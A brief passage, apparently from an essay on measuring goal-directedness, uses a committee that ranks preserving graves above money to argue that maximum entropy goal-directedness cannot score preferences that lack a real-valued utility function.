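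Changing the circumstances can also reveal goals that have no utility function. Suppose the committee gives the graveyard strict priority over money, and the developer changes his plan so that the flats would cover some of the graves. If the committee then opposes the plan, and supports it again when he reverses the change, the goal of preserving the graves explains its choices. Maximum entropy goal-directedness could not score the committee's whole ranking, because the calculation requires a real number for every outcome.
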